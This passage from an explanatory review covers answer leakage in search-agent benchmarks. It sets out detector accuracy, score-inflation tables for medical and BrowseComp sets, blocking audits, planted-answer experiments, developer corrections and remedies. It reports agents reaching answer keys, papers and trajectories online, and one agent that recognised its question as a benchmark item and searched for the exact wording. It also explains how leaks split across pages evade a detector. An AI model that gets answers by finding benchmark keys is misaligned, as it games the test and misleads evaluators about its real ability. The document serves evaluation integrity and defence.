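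On a search benchmark, the middle type includes the article the question was written from. Finding that article is the task on BrowseComp, so a checker there should treat it as ordinary evidence and look instead for pages that state the answer and identify it as the answer to the benchmark's question.

To test the detector for explicit answers, people annotated the first 160 questions of Medbullets, a set of practice questions for US medical licensing exams. The detector found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. But it flagged only ten turns across all 298 questions in the set, so 83.3% must mean either five leaks out of six or ten out of twelve. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about half. On MedQA, a larger set of licensing questions, people confirmed 37 of the 39 flagged turns (a precision of 94.9%) but didn't look for leaks that the detector had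 missed. The detector would probably miss a page that rewords the question and then answers it, because the judge's instructions require the exact wording.

### What leaked answers did to medical scores

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on six medical question sets with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that shows its full record. The table combines their subgroups to compare questions with and without an explicit answer leak.

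| Question set | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 42 of 544 | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 94.9% | 84.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 73.9% | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 3 of 149 | 100% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 88.9% | 75.8% |

The paper's headline claim is that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. This figure seems to be the gap between two of the agent's scores on HLE-149, a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the questions without a metadata flag. The two scores cover different sets of questions, and a metadata flag may mean only a link to GitHub. If the agent had got all three questions with leaked answers wrong, its score would have fallen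 by only 2.0 points.

The effect may be larger on MedMCQA, where nearly a quarter of the questions had a leaked answer. If the agent would otherwise have done as well on those 507 questions as on the rest, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its score. If it would have scored only 72.5% on them, which was its accuracy on the full set without search, the leaks added about 5.4 points.

Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are about equally hard, but their MedQA results are evidence against this. The agent scored 92.8% on questions without a metadata flag and 88.0% on those with one. A suspicious address in the search results is unlikely to make an agent that much worse. More likely, the agent searches longer on hard questions and so has more chances to find a flagged page. The opposite bias is also possible, since the model may have learned a question in training if many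 websites have copied it.

Comparing the agent's provisional answers before and after a leak within the same run avoids this problem. On MedQA, 7.7% were correct just before the leaked page and 89.7% just after it. On MedMCQA, the figures were 19.3% and 79.5%. These jumps probably overstate the leak's effect, because a turn with no answer counted as wrong, and an agent often hasn't proposed an answer mid-search.

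The researchers also estimated that an explicit leak raised the agent's chance of reaching the correct answer for the first time at each later turn, by a factor ranging from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE-149. The HLE-149 estimate is based on five leaked turns and has a 95% interval of 2.5 to 32. Metadata flags were associated with a lower chance on five of the six sets.

Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the model evidently knew most of these answers already, and the leaks can't have raised its score by much. But they still make those runs unusable as evidence that the agent can search.

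Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, stress this difference between being able to find an answer and using it. They ran 40 web searches about 20 software-repair tasks from a public benchmark. Seven searches led directly to the accepted solution and another 23 led to part of it, but this doesn't show that any agent used what could be found. They also found a leaderboard's record of 29 visits to copies of the GAIA benchmark. Because a different agent had made those visits, they left their verdict on the agent they were auditing as "unknown".

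### The audit of BrowseComp runs

A leak should matter more on BrowseComp, where models are much less likely to know the answer beforehand. Pang and colleagues audited runs by five open models. Software flagged queries and page requests aimed at the benchmark or at sites that host it, and a judge model checked whether the returned text closely matched the question. They counted a run as leaked only if both checks were positive. They then blocked the web pages, restricted access to local files and compared the scores.

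| Model | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those questions | Same questions, access blocked | Accuracy on all other questions | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.2% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 63.6% | 0.1 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 59.8% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 2.7 points |
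| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 69.4% | 0.6 points |

The figures for Agents-A1 are consistent. Its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 45.1 points, and 11.2% of 45.1 is about 5.1, which matches the fall in its overall score from 63.4% to 58.3%. For the other four models, the same calculation comes within about 0.2 points of the published fall.

The column for all other questions isn't in the paper but was calculated from its published figures. It shows that it is unsafe to assume the leaked questions are as difficult as the others. With access blocked, Agents-A1 did worse on the leaked questions than on the others, while Apodex-mini did better on them. Comparing leaked questions with other questions would therefore give a leak effect of about 32 points for Agents-A1 and 17 for Apodex-mini. Comparing the same leaked questions with and without access gives 45 and 5.

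Some of the fall in accuracy may be chance, because the paper reports no second run without the blocks. The blocks also remove GitHub and Hugging Face pages that an agent might legitimately need.

The agent could also solve many of the leaked questions properly. The percentages for Agents-A1 correspond to about 142 questions, of which it got about 130 right with access and 66 without. Marking every leaked success wrong would have lowered its overall score by about 10 points, twice the measured fall.

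One agent recognised that its question probably came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a record with the answer, which it had already worked out from independent pages. Another agent read a correction to the answer key in a GitHub discussion and was still marked wrong.

Researchers had put much of this material online. The agents found answers in papers that print example questions, in logs of earlier evaluations and in other agents' published trajectories. One agent searched for the data file of DeepHalluBench, the hallucination benchmark described earlier, and found its answer there because DeepHalluBench reuses some BrowseComp questions.

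### Planting a right or a wrong answer

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, avoid both the difference in difficulty and the side effects of blocking by planting the leaked answer themselves. They run each question in three versions: with no planted page, with a page that contains the correct answer, and with the same page containing a wrong answer of the same type. If success depends on the planted answer, the agent should do better when that answer is correct than when it is wrong.

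On 135 HotpotQA questions, three small open models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with a page that gave the right answer than with one that gave a wrong answer. This gap combines the help from the right answer with the harm from the wrong one, so it doesn't estimate how much a real leak inflates a score. It also doesn't measure how often leaks occur, because the researchers planted every leak.

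The researchers also split the leak between two pages, one linking the question to a code and the other linking the code to the answer. The correct answer still beat the wrong one by 11.8 and 14.6 points for the two models tested. A detector that looked for a single page covering both the question and the answer did worse than chance at picking out these runs. This was expected, because the researchers had built the pages to score low on that detector. But real leaks can also be split across pages, and a detector like this could miss them.

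Leaks can also hide real differences between agents. The larger of two Qwen models led the smaller by 5.0 points without a planted page, but the lead disappeared when both could find the correct answer.

### Developers' own corrections

Anthropic has published several corrections to its search scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detector found three more single-agent BrowseComp runs with "unintended solutions". Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent test, the detector found 11 such runs. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaks blocked, and eight of the 11 were still correct.

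For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic marked nine further single-agent runs wrong, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. In the multi-agent test, five of the 11 flagged questions were still answered correctly when rerun. Each correction is less than one percentage point, much smaller than the one for Agents-A1. The corrections cover only runs that the original detector missed and the improved one caught, so they don't give the total number of leaks.

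For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic applied a blocklist to both searching and opening pages. Another Claude model then read every transcript and flagged possible leaks, people reviewed the flagged ones, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a judge model use a finer scale, from 0 for no evidence of a leak to 3 for an agent that demonstrably reached the answer and passed as a result. Such a scale helps distinguish agents that only opened a leaked page from agents that passed because of it.

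### Remedies and what they cost

Blocking known pages is the easiest remedy, but somebody has to keep finding new ones. Anthropic's published blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam has 27 patterns, ranging from whole sites, including Hugging Face and several homework services, to single blog and forum posts. A broader list catches more leaks but also blocks legitimate sources. For example, a question about the history of a software project might need GitHub.

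Other simple barriers also have gaps. Some benchmarks require users to register before downloading the data, but Han and colleagues found that third parties had uploaded open copies, sometimes after removing the marker text that lets developers exclude a benchmark from training. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages older than the benchmark, but their filter relies on dates that some pages lack. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that such filters are not enough for credible tests on past events, and recommend stronger safeguards or saved snapshots of the web.

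With a fixed collection like BrowseComp-Plus, the curators control every page and can test all agents on the same text. But the collection takes work to build, and it is a poor test of how an agent copes with a live search engine. Curated sources can also still leak answers. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the PubMed database, Wang and colleagues report leaks for 65 of 100 questions in the appendix to their paper and for 78% in the main text. Some of these leaks may be legitimate, since an agent that finds the right abstract has arguably searched well.

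If a benchmark's questions are private, its answer key stays off the web unless someone publishes it. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. The questions also become less private with each use, because they pass through the agents' developers and search providers.

Outsiders need published trajectories to check a developer's claims about leaks and to look for leaks the developer missed. But a published trajectory contains the question, a route to the answer and often the answer itself, and Pang and colleagues found agents reading such files. Han and colleagues recommend releasing full trajectories for open agents and summaries for proprietary ones. For both kinds of agent, it would be safer to publish only the page addresses and leak counts, and to give the full records to auditors who agree not to repost them.

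A developer testing on the live web can block the known pages, log everything and scan the logs for leaks that got through. The developer should then block the new leaks and rerun the flagged questions and a random sample of unflagged ones, to show how much scores change by chance. The published result should include the number of flagged runs and the scores before and after the rerun, since marking every flagged success wrong penalises agents for questions they could have solved anyway.
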